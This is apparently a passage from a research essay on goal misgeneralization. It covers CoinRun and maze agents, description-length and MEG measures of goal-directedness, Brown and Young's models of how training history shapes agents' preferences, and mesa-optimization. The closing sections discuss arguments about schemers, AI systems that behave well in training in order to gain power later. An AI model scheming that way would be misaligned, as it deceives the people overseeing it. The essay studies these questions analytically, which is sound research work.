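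Thinking in goals did help the researchers decide what to test. They checked that agents with low reward still reached the corner or the dish, which showed that the agents had kept their skills. In ACE, the person picked the intended outcome from two pictures of success, which is much easier than choosing between sets of activations. But the person was stating the designer's goal, and the procedure did not require the agent to have had one.

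The feature account guided one design choice, which was meant to cause the failure. In the dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the agent the position of the cheese in one input channel and the position of the dish in six identical ones, to encourage it to rely on the dish and make the misgeneralization clearer. The rewards for both objects stayed the same, so a description of the goals alone gives no reason to expect the extra channels to matter. The corresponding remedy would be to give the cheese six channels and the dish one.

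## When does naming a goal describe behaviour more briefly than listing responses?

Any policy is optimal for a reward that pays for whatever the policy does. If the policy $\pi$ always makes the same move in the same situation, that reward is

$$R_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does, as part of a proof about inferring what people want. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives a similar utility function to a creature that just twitches on the ground.

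$R_\pi$ is useless as a description of a goal because writing it down requires already knowing every move the agent makes. A claim about an agent's goal is informative only if the goal is simpler to describe than the policy. An observer can then guess the goal from a few runs and predict what the agent will do in the others.

### Counting in bits

Suppose an agent in a grid of 100 squares has four moves. Picking one of them takes two yes-or-no answers, or 2 bits, so a table with a move for every square takes 200 bits. Naming one square as the goal takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits.

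| Description | What it has to specify | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Table of responses | A move for each of the 100 squares | 200 |
| The reward $R_\pi$ | The rewarded move for each of the 100 squares | 200 |
| Target square | One square, and a rule for finding a route | 6.6 + $c$ |
| "Always right" | One move | 2 |

The target is useless without the route-finding rule, which takes $c$ bits. In an open grid, "move closer" is enough. In a maze, the rule has to search for a path. If a program for this takes 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, the goal description is five times as long as the 200-bit table for one maze. But the same program works in every maze, while the observer needs a new table for each. (Both descriptions take the layout of the maze as given.) Six tables take 1,200 bits, so the goal description is shorter from the sixth maze on. Langosco and colleagues trained their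 agents on 100,000 levels, where a table of moves would be far longer than the goal description.

The feature account doesn't need a table of responses, though. In a maze, the agent's responses must together amount to some way of finding a route, and describing that takes about the same number of bits whether we call it a planner or a set of responses. We then only need to compare how many bits each account takes to specify where the agent goes.

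Mistakes cost bits too, because an observer has to correct them. If a description gives the right move a share $q$ of the time, and the errors are spread evenly over the other three moves, the corrections cost

$$-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{3}$$

bits per move. At $q=0.9$ this is 0.63 bits, against 2 bits with no description at all. At $q=0.5$ it is 1.79, so "always right" is nearly worthless in a maze where right is correct half the time. Where right is always correct, it is the best description available. Brevity favours a goal over a table, but it doesn't favour a goal over a directional bias unless the level makes the agent turn.

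The same calculation applies to the $n=5$ maze agent. It succeeds in 71.4% of mazes, so stating whether it will reach the cheese takes 0.86 bits per maze on average. The three-distance regression, which is 82.4% accurate, reduces this to about 0.67 bits. Naming the cheese as the destination doesn't shorten the statement of whether the agent gets there, but it saves up to 2 bits at each junction once the agent is on its way.

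### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this kind of comparison into a probability. The contrast between agents and devices in Langosco and colleagues' definition comes from this paper. We can describe the same system either as an agent with an objective or as a device with a fixed rule. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" is about as short as "keep the temperature near the setting". The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo does not search when it runs on its own, but "choose moves that win at Go" is still far shorter than a list of its weights.

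For a system that receives inputs $x$ and produces outputs $y$, the average probability of the outputs over all devices, and over all agents, is

$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_{d} w_d\, d(y\mid x), \qquad M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_{u} w_u\, \pi_u(y\mid x)$$

Here $d$ is a device, $\pi_u$ is an agent that pursues the goal $u$, mostly with the best move and sometimes with a mistaken one, and the weights $w$ express how plausible each was beforehand. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

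$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for an event of probability $p$, so any probability can be restated as a description length. A goal description is shorter than a list of responses if it predicts the agent's moves well enough to save more bits than naming the goal takes.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that an experimenter moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. The only possible goals were the balloons. A device could respond to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which already allows about $10^{14}$ different rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, $-\ln M_g$ was 11.31 and $-\ln M_d$ was 18.16, so

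$$P(\text{agent})=\frac{e^{-11.31}}{e^{-11.31}+e^{-18.16}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-6.85}}\approx 0.999$$

A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent. Triangles that ran in circles or followed the walls were classified as devices. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts the wall-follower's path better than the goal of avoiding walls does.

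The result can depend on whether the observer allows goals to change. One triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When goals could change partway, the agent score was 30.3, far better than the device score of 64.5 (lower scores are better). With fixed goals, the agent score was 92.1, and the triangle would have counted as a device. Allowing the switch was reasonable but carried a penalty in probability, and a similar penalty should apply to any claim that the maze agent has several goals.

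### Four scripted runs

Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization uses these two averages. The same method also gives the probability of each candidate objective, given the run. Laurent Orseau ran their test of the definition in a 20×20 grid, where every accessible square was a possible goal. The table gives the scores for four kinds of run, and lower scores mean a better fit.

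| Run | What the script does | Agent score | Device score | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Takes the shortest path to the usual goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Takes the shortest path to the old goal after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Moves at random from an unfamiliar start for 50 steps, unless it hits the one route it knows | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
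| Robust | Takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

(The rounded scores in the third row give 0.047, not 0.067. Rounding is enough to explain the gap.)

The formulas classify the four cases correctly, but the cases were easy. A script produced every run, and the misgeneralizing script was written to take the shortest path to a fixed square. The devices were also at a disadvantage because they responded only to the type of cell in front of them, while the agents had access to their position. Langosco and colleagues didn't apply the test to the CoinRun or maze networks, so nobody has checked whether the agents for which the phenomenon was named meet the formal condition in its definition.

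### What the formulas would make of "always right"

A rough calculation suggests how the test treats a directional bias. Suppose a run goes right along a corridor of 20 plain squares to a dead end, in a grid with 400 open squares. One goal in 400 is the end of the corridor, and a quarter of all devices respond to an empty cell ahead by moving right. Both explain every move, and both pay the same factor of 1/21 for not knowing the error rate in advance. Other goals and devices add almost nothing, so

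$$\frac{p_{\text{agt}}}{p_{\text{dev}}}\approx\frac{\frac{1}{400}\cdot\frac{1}{21}}{\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{21}}=\frac{1}{100}$$

The probability of an agent is about 1%. Under the definition, this run wouldn't count as goal misgeneralization however little reward it earned.

If one of the 20 moves is a turn that the path to the target requires but the device's rule doesn't predict, the probability that the system is an agent rises to about 38%. With two such turns, it rises to about 94%. One such turn can therefore be stronger evidence for an agent than any number of extra squares in a straight line.

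Besides walking right, the CoinRun agent jumps over gaps and avoids enemies, and a list of those responses would take far more than 2 bits. An observer who knew the game's physics could derive many of the jumps from "get as far right as possible without dying". This is the same argument as for AlphaGo, and it is the best case for calling the CoinRun agent goal-directed, but it supports a goal of going right, not of reaching the wall. It also doesn't count the observer's model of the game as part of the description, whereas the feature account has to spell that part out.

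The corridor calculation depends heavily on the prior, the weights that the observer starts with. If the observer had considered only four possible goals, as in the balloon grid, the corridor run would have been a tie. Langosco and colleagues concede that it is generally hard to define a useful prior over objectives and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. An observer could find out how an agent with a given goal behaves by training one on that goal and watching it. But each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 GPU hours, so even 400 candidate goals would take 12,000.

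Orseau and colleagues describe a difficulty with trying to avoid the problem by considering every possible program and giving shorter ones more weight. Some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so anything describable as an agent is also describable as a device, with a description longer by a fixed amount. If the prior also penalizes slow programs, everything may instead start to look like an agent, because the agent description's planning time is not penalized. They suggest compensating by penalizing long goals twice as heavily.

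Armstrong and Mindermann reach a stronger conclusion, that brevity alone can't separate an agent's goal from the way it pursues that goal. They split a policy into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into moves. Anyone who has both can compute the policy, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. But several absurd pairs also come close to that minimum, including one whose planner ignores the reward and always outputs the same policy. For the maze agent, a program for walking to the corner is therefore about equally long whether we label the corner as a goal or as part of a built-in routine. We can use brevity to decide that the description should mention the corner, but not to choose between those labels.

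The same argument makes it hard to distinguish a wrong goal from a missing skill. "It wants to go right and is good at it" and "it wants coins but can't recognize one away from the end wall" may fit the same CoinRun runs. Although the second looks clumsier, choosing the shortest combination of goal and skill is not a reliable way to decide between them, because Armstrong and Mindermann expect the explanation that people find reasonable to be longer than the absurd ones.

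### How far from random?

A different measure ignores devices altogether. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's intentional stance and calculate how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. For a single choice between $n$ options in situation $s$, the score is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\ln\tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

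where $\pi_\beta$ is a model agent that pursues the utility function $U$ with a degree of competence $\beta$. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The name refers to the way they build the model agent, which is as random as it can be for its level of success.

In one example, a mouse stands in a corridor with cheese at one end. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln 0.5\approx 0.19$. One that always goes there gets the maximum score, $\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

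When the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 for wanting cheese and 0.69 for wanting to be on the right. When the cheese is equally often on either side, the first score falls to 0 and the second stays at 0.69, so MEG detects the misgeneralization. But the mouse gets the highest possible score with only a directional bias, because MEG compares the goal with chance and never with a short rule. A high score for the CoinRun agent would therefore not favour the goal account over the feature account.

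MacDermott and colleagues avoid the triviality problem by letting the experimenter choose which outcomes the goal may concern. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so they recommend using other outcomes, such as positions. They also prove that if an agent's actions affect one outcome only through another, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. In CoinRun training levels, the agent's position determines whether it gets the coin, so its score for the coin can never exceed its score for the proxy, position.

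The best-scoring goal can also differ from the one that produced the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal area in a small grid from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and worked out the best policy for each size. The score for the actual reward fell as the task got easier. But when they searched for the goal with the highest score, the score stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest rewarding squares and a narrower goal fitted that behaviour better.

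Another limitation is that the score depends on the situations the agent visits. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might be those that still predict behaviour after the situation changes, while spurious ones predict it only in the original setting. They cite the CoinRun work here but leave the idea to future research.

Later measures have been applied to language models. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues first estimate what a model can do and then measure how much of that capability it uses on a task, from 0 for random performance to 1 for full use. A model that can't solve a task could still score 1 by using all the capability it has. This helps to separate motivation from skill, but the experimenter chooses the task, so a low score wouldn't reveal what the model was pursuing instead. Researchers have also summarized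 the behaviour of trained maze agents by fitting preference scores to their choices.

### Can a summary be a cause?

Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has found it. He considered beliefs and desires real in this sense because they let us predict people without tracking what happens in their brains. An illustration by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, reproduced on the website Geometry Matters, shows that such patterns come in degrees. It has six checkerboard images of 65 KB each, with more noise in each successive image. They compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB, and the last has no usable pattern left.

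A good summary of behaviour need not describe its cause. "It is heading for the sea" predicts quite well where a river will end up, in many landscapes and even when the river detours around hills. But the water only runs downhill, so a river that enters a closed basin stops there, as an observer who knew about slopes would have expected. Similarly, "it heads for the corner" might compress a maze agent's behaviour very well without describing what produces it.

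Dennett's defenders can reply that he never claimed otherwise. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* contrasts his view with theories in which a reason for acting is an inner state that causes the action. For Dennett, a reason is the best explanation that someone could give. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure and that the proposed measures show only how well a model fits a system. That seems right about the priors, but it understates what is objective. Once the observer has fixed the candidate goals and devices, how well each fits the system is a matter of fact, and the goals may fit poorly.

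They also doubt that researchers will find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the raw weights to another program, which did no better than chance at identifying the task. This is weak evidence about the maze agent, because the edits that redirected it were a much more direct test than sorting networks by their weights.

A better reply to the objection is to require that the goal description stay accurate when actions affect the world differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. The river doesn't adapt, since it runs downhill whatever lies at the bottom. Whether a trained network meets the definition depends on what counts as adapting. If further training counts, nearly everything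 that learns by reinforcement qualifies, including the agent that felled all its trees and later learned to spare some. If the weights must stay fixed, the CoinRun agent did badly, since it kept pressing right when the end wall let it through. The maze agent changes its route when the walls are different, but it can see the walls. A harder test would swap the effects of "up" and "left" and give the agent some way to detect the swap.

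Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion than Dennett's. A physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can interpret the system's states as that pattern. Parts of the maze network do well by this standard. For example, a program can read the position of the cheese from channel 55 by finding the highest value in a 16×16 grid. Nobody has reported a channel that marks the corner in the same way.

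## Can an agent's choices in new situations be predicted from its training history?

Orseau, MacDermott and their colleagues score descriptions of past runs. It would be more useful to use an agent's training record to predict what it will do in a new situation. This is hard because the training reward is ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues compare this ambiguity to a known problem in inferring rewards from behaviour.

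*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* guesses that training selects the simplest goal that works. If a network has three parameters, a goal that fixes one of them leaves a whole surface of networks that pursue it, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, so training is more likely to reach the surface. An agent should therefore be more likely to learn "go to the end of the level" than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". The paper proposes training a few hundred copies of a network to see where they end up, but there was no time to run the experiment. A commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than which solution is simplest.

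Brown and Young have since studied how training history shapes an agent's choices, using many agents and a deliberately simple task.

### Twelve objects to train on, 24 to choose from

Each maze is an 8×8 grid in which every square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent sees the whole maze and can move in four directions. It earns 1 point for reaching an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the object. The agent and the object start in random squares, so location can't serve as a proxy for the object. But if the maze contains no other objects, "go to red things", "go to crosses" and "go to any object" all earn full reward.

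The goals came in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, ring and diamond). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps with PPO. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black goals. They left out blue second goals because blue, like red, uses one colour channel and should behave the same way. This gave 108 agents. Further training runs with a distractor, an object that gives no reward, brought the total to 298.

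The researchers tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. The set was this large because they had added green, which had appeared only on distractors, and two new shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond. For each pair, they ran the agent in 100 mazes and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

### One score per object

To check whether the choices were coherent, Brown and Young borrowed the Elo system that ranks chess players. Each object gets one score, $V$, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B depends only on the difference:

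$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

If this works, 24 scores can replace the results of 276 pairs. It fails if the agent's preferences form a cycle, for example if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Ramanauskas and Şimşek list one such agent among their 512. It chose cyan over yellow, yellow over purple and purple over cyan, but they attribute this to chance because the margins were so small.

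Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Brown and Young point out that nothing in training required this, because the agents had been rewarded for reaching only one object at a time.

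But a ranking isn't strong evidence that the agent compares objects. If each object attracted the agent with a fixed strength, and the agent usually went to the one that attracted it more, its choices would form a ranking too. The scores are also averages over 100 random mazes, so they hide any effect of distance. They can predict how often an agent chooses a ring over a cross, but not what it will do in a maze where the ring is two steps away and the cross is ten.

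### How training shaped the scores

Brown and Young estimated how much each agent valued a feature, such as red, by averaging the scores of all objects with that feature. Shape usually counted for more than colour. The cross was the strongest feature and black, the colour of the walls, was the weakest. The agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red things, but the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. A prediction that the second agent would favour shape would have been wrong.

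Early training also affected later preferences. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses came to value crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, which earned no reward in the second stage. This fits poorly with the idea that training selects the simplest goal, since valuing only crosses would have been enough in the second stage.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent that trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned that a light means food learns little about a tone later added to the light, because the light already predicts the food. Likewise, an agent that already goes to red things will reach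 a red cross without paying attention to its shape. The training curves fit this explanation. An agent's reward often dropped when its goal changed, but in some cases it didn't, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued.

Agents whose training goals had included more distinct features pursued more kinds of object. Even so, most objects had an average score below zero, where zero means the agent reached neither object.

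### Simulating training with ten numbers

Brown and Young wanted to predict these results without running the agents. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each of the four colours and six shapes, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

An object is a list, $\phi$, of ten entries, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. Its value is

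$$V(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $w$ holds the ten numbers and $S$, the saliency matrix, controls how quickly the agent learns each feature and how learning one feature affects another. If $S$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the value of a red cross is just the number for red plus the number for cross.

The method then turns values into choices. Reaching no object has a value of 0, so when one object is present, the probability that the agent reaches it is

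$$p = \frac{e^{V}}{1+e^{V}}$$

With two objects, each option's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its value.

To simulate training on a goal, the method adjusts $w$ in small steps so as to increase

$$J = p + \tau\, h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The first term stands for reward. The second, the entropy, is largest when the agent is equally likely to reach the object or not, so it works against complete certainty, and $\tau$ sets its strength. For a goal $\phi$ with no distractor, the gradient is

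$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau V)\,p(1-p)\,S^{\top}\phi$$

It is positive in the direction of the goal's features as long as $V$ is below $1/\tau$, and zero when $V = 1/\tau$. Training therefore pushes the goal's value to a fixed target, $1/\tau$, and stops there. If the simulation runs for long enough, it takes the old numbers $w_0$ to

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

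The numerator is how far the goal's value still is from the target. All the settings of $w$ that give the goal exactly the target value form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in ten dimensions. Training projects $w$ onto this hyperplane, meaning it moves $w$ to the nearest point on it. This is the smallest change that reaches the target, so anything the new goal doesn't involve stays as it was.

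### Red crosses, then red rings

Suppose $S$ is the identity matrix, all ten numbers start at zero and $\tau$ is 0.5, which makes the target value 2. Training on red crosses has to raise the sum of red and cross from 0 to 2. The two features share the increase equally, so each becomes 1.

The agent then trains on red rings. Red is already worth 1, so a red ring starts only 1 short of the target, and red and ring each gain 0.5. Red is now worth 1.5, cross 1 and ring 0.5. Ring has gained half as much as cross did, although the agent trained on red crosses and red rings until both reached the same target.

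Blue still has a value of 0, so a blue cross is worth 1 and a blue ring 0.5. In runs where the agent reaches one of the two, it should choose the cross about 62% of the time and the ring about 38%. Across all runs, the shares should be about 51% for the cross, 31% for the ring and 19% for neither.

The table shows what other training histories would give under the same assumptions.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Chooses blue cross over blue ring |
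|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Red crosses, then red rings | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Both goals at the same time | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Red rings, then red crosses | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Red rings only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

An observer who knew only the latest goal, red rings, would expect the agent in the second row to choose the ring. More surprisingly, the model also predicts that this agent will prefer its old goal, a red cross, to the red ring it has just finished training on, because its value for the cross is now 2.5 and its value for the ring is 2.

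If the two goals shared no feature, the order of training would make no difference. Training on red crosses and blue rings, in either order, leaves all four features at 1. Brown and Young found the same pattern in the real agents, whose final values depended strongly on the order only when the two goals shared a feature.

### What the saliency matrix adds

The identity matrix always splits the gain equally, so it can't explain why the red-cross agent followed shape and the red-diamond agent followed colour. Brown and Young therefore estimated $S$ from data. They started with a guess for $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value, simulated each agent's training and compared the predicted choices with the real ones. They then adjusted the guess to reduce the error and repeated this over about 82,000 combinations of agent and pair. $S$ has 55 free entries, so with $\tau$ and the starting value the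 method has 57 hyperparameters, and all 298 agents share them.

If the ten numbers start at zero, training on a goal $\phi$ gives another object $\phi'$ the value

$$V(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{\top}\phi}{\phi\cdot SS^{\top}\phi}$$

so $SS^{\top}$ works as a measure of how similar two objects are to the network. Its diagonal entries show how readily each feature picks up value. They are 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for both the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. By the formula, about 67% of a red cross's value comes from its shape, while about 56% of a red diamond's value comes from its colour. This matches what the two agents preferred.

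The other entries measure what Brown and Young call feature confusion, where training on one feature changes the value of another. Training on diamonds raises the value of circles but, contrary to what a person might expect, has almost no effect on the value of hollow diamonds, which get their value from rings instead. Perhaps the network responds to whether a shape is filled in. No agent trained with circles or hollow diamonds as goals, so we can infer little from the data about how quickly an agent would learn them.

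### How well the predictions did

Brown and Young measured error as the KL divergence between the predicted and observed shares of the three outcomes, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They compared the method with four altered versions of it and with a uniform guess of one third for each outcome. The table shows the error on held-out training histories, and the error on two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents.

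| Model | Hyperparameters | Held-out histories | Fitted to one stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 57 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Adds values for pairs of features, without feature confusion | 67 | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| No feature confusion | 12 | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 57 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Uniform guess | 0 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

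The last column shows the most impressive result. A model fitted only to agents with one goal still predicts persistence and blocking when the goal changes, because the second stage starts from the numbers produced by the first. The method also carried over from training without distractors to training with them, with an error of 0.154.

To see how much the predictions could improve, the researchers fitted values to each agent's observed choices. Fitting a separate value for every feature and agent (2,980 numbers) gave an error of 0.125, and fitting one for every object and agent (7,152 numbers) gave 0.092. The full method uses 57 numbers and had an error of 0.151 on the same data, so it achieves most of the accuracy possible with any sum of feature values.

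Brown and Young also report that the method picks the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs. When they left out the runs that reached neither object and rescaled the rest, the figure fell to 79.03%. This lower figure is probably the fairer comparison with the 89.73% for the Elo scores, which also predict a choice between two objects. Predictions from an agent's training history are therefore clearly less accurate than predictions from its observed choices, though much more accurate than a coin toss.

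### The order hardly mattered overall

The model that ignores order did almost as well as the full method. On held-out histories they differed by 0.002, less than the standard error of either figure. Brown and Young conclude that order effects exist but account for a small part of the variation, and that their model may not yet capture them properly.

One reason is that order can matter much only when the two goals share one feature and differ in the other. This is true of 40 of the 96 two-stage histories without distractors. In another 48 the goals share no features, and in the remaining 8 they are the same. Even in those 40, many of the 276 test pairs don't involve the features in question.

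These results qualify the commenter's suggestion about learning order. The model that used only the last training stage did much worse than the others, so earlier training matters. But knowing which goals the agent had trained on was enough to predict most choices, without knowing their order. Order might matter more with longer sequences of goals, which nobody has tried in these mazes.

### One seed for each agent

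Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that a new seed can change what an agent pursues.

Brown and Young argue that their many related training histories serve a similar purpose to extra seeds. This is reasonable for averages. The finding that crosses count for more than black rests on many agents, so a few odd seeds would hardly change it. The argument is less convincing for a case study of one agent, such as the red-diamond agent that preferred red, because an agent trained with another seed might have preferred diamonds.

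Their results give a rough upper limit on how much luck mattered. The method predicts the same choices for every agent with the same history, so it can't capture differences between seeds, while scores fitted to each agent separately can. The difference in error between the two is about 0.06, which also includes the method's other mistakes. Replacing the uniform guess with the training history reduces the error by about 0.22, more than three times as much. In these mazes, history seems to have mattered more than luck on average.

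The average could still hide unusual agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained one agent to reach a red line and found that it slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem and headed competently for the blue line when the other line was green. They don't know why it learned to seek blue. A saliency matrix shared by all agents could describe a general tendency to confuse red with blue, but not a tendency that appears in one seed out of a hundred. Training about 20 agents on red crosses and then red rings, changing only the seed, would show how much their choices vary around a single prediction.

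### A goal as a sum of feature values

Brown and Young write about what agents value and which goals they learn, but their model represents the agent in the worked example with three numbers, 1.5 for red, 1 for cross and 0.5 for ring. Supporters of the goal account and the feature account would use the same equation and predict the same choices for all 276 pairs, whether they call these numbers the strengths of the agent's desires or of its learned responses.

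The method draws on both traditions. Its rule for choosing comes from the theory of rational preferences, with some randomness added. Its rule for learning, as Brown and Young point out, closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of Pavlovian conditioning. That model explains why an animal salivates at a light without assuming that the animal has goals.

Unlike the looser versions of the feature account, this one is precise enough to predict the choices of agents left out of the fitting. But it first needs data from similar agents. Brown and Young attribute the strength of shape to their convolutional network, and they would have to fit the matrix again for a different kind of network.

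The two accounts coincide here because the objects were built from separable parts. If values simply add up, then for any such agent

$$V(\text{red cross}) + V(\text{blue ring}) = V(\text{red ring}) + V(\text{blue cross})$$

An experimenter could reward an agent for choosing red crosses and blue rings, with red rings and blue crosses as distractors. No assignment of values to red, blue, cross and ring would make both rewarded objects worth more than both distractors. A network might well learn the task anyway, and the model would then need a separate value for each combination of color and shape.

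Even in the existing mazes, an object's value to the agents seems to be more than the sum of its feature values. Giving each object its own value fitted the agents better than summing feature values did, although a model with more parameters always fits better. Adding values for pairs of features also helped when the model had no feature confusion, reducing the held-out error from 0.179 to 0.164. Brown and Young acknowledge that values may not add up this way in tasks with a more complicated structure. Ten fixed values for colours and shapes can't describe how a key's value depends on whether anything is locked, or how the cheese attracted the maze agent less the further it was from the corner.

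The model also leaves out how the agent gets to an object. It assigns a probability to arriving and treats every other ending as "neither". An agent that ignored rings would look the same in the data as one that headed for them but kept getting stuck behind walls, and the model would give both a low value for rings.

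## What else does calling it a goal imply, and do these agents show it?

People who say that an agent learned the wrong goal usually mean more than that a goal predicts its choices. They tend to expect the agent to have a single objective that stays the same across situations, and to plan how to reach it. They also expect it to find another route if its usual one is blocked, to pursue whatever helps it reach the objective, and to become more dangerous as it becomes more skilled. An agent can meet the published definitions of goal misgeneralization without having any of these properties.

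Much of what "goal" implies here comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. If training produces a network that does this, the network is a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective is its mesa-objective.

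The stronger expectations apply to the mesa-objective, not to the behavioural objective that an observer infers. A mesa-optimizer computes its actions from its mesa-objective, so Hubinger and colleagues expect it to keep pursuing that objective when its surroundings change. Langosco and colleagues don't claim to have found a mesa-optimizer, but they warn about what competent agents with wrong goals might do. The table compares these expectations with the nearest evidence from the agents.

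| What "goal" suggests | Who draws the inference | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One stable objective | Hubinger and colleagues | The CoinRun actor and critic follow different proxies, and the maze agent's pull towards cheese depends on where the cheese is |
| Planning | Hubinger and colleagues | No direct test on the CoinRun or maze agents |
| New means when the usual ones fail | Hubinger and colleagues | No detour test in CoinRun, and only one route in each maze |
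| Instrumental subgoals | Langosco and colleagues | An agent that collects keys it can't use |
| More danger with more skill | Langosco and colleagues | No direct test, but two suggestive cases |

### One objective or many influences

Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that they assume a system that performs search will have a coherent objective. They think the assumption is reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

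Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack the idea more directly. Their main target is the argument that training will probably turn advanced AI systems into schemers, which behave well in training to gain power later, because many more goals would lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. They distinguish two views of goals. Goal realism holds that a system's goal comes first and explains its behaviour. Goal reductionism, which they defend, holds that the system learns a collection of heuristics that are active in particular contexts, and that people may or may not find it useful to sum these up as a goal. Belrose later explained that this part of the essay was a fallback, needed only if their main objection to counting goals fails, but it is the part of interest for the CoinRun and maze agents.

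One of their arguments is that a network with a separate slot for its goal, and general machinery that could serve any goal placed there, has to keep information that matters only for goals it doesn't have. Training on one task does little to encourage that. The maze network partly fits this argument. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the agent pursue cheese more strongly, so nobody has found a setting that controls how strongly it does so. But writing a position into one channel did redirect the agent, at least near its usual path, which is a little like filling in a slot.

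Another argument is that even an explicit inner objective would not matter much. Belrose and Pope consider a hospital planner that asks a language model for operation plans, scores each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the one with the lowest score. With a vast number of plans to choose from, they expect it to settle on something like telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the management into cancelling surgery. The example is a good reason not to assume that a system with an inner score will flexibly pursue an outcome. It is less reassuring about safety, since a hospital that never operates would harm many patients.

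Belrose and Pope also revive a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots catch the same flies, as long as the dots around them are mostly flies. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which one the frog aims at, and concluded that natural selection couldn't determine it. Belrose and Pope reply that selection only has to produce creatures that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

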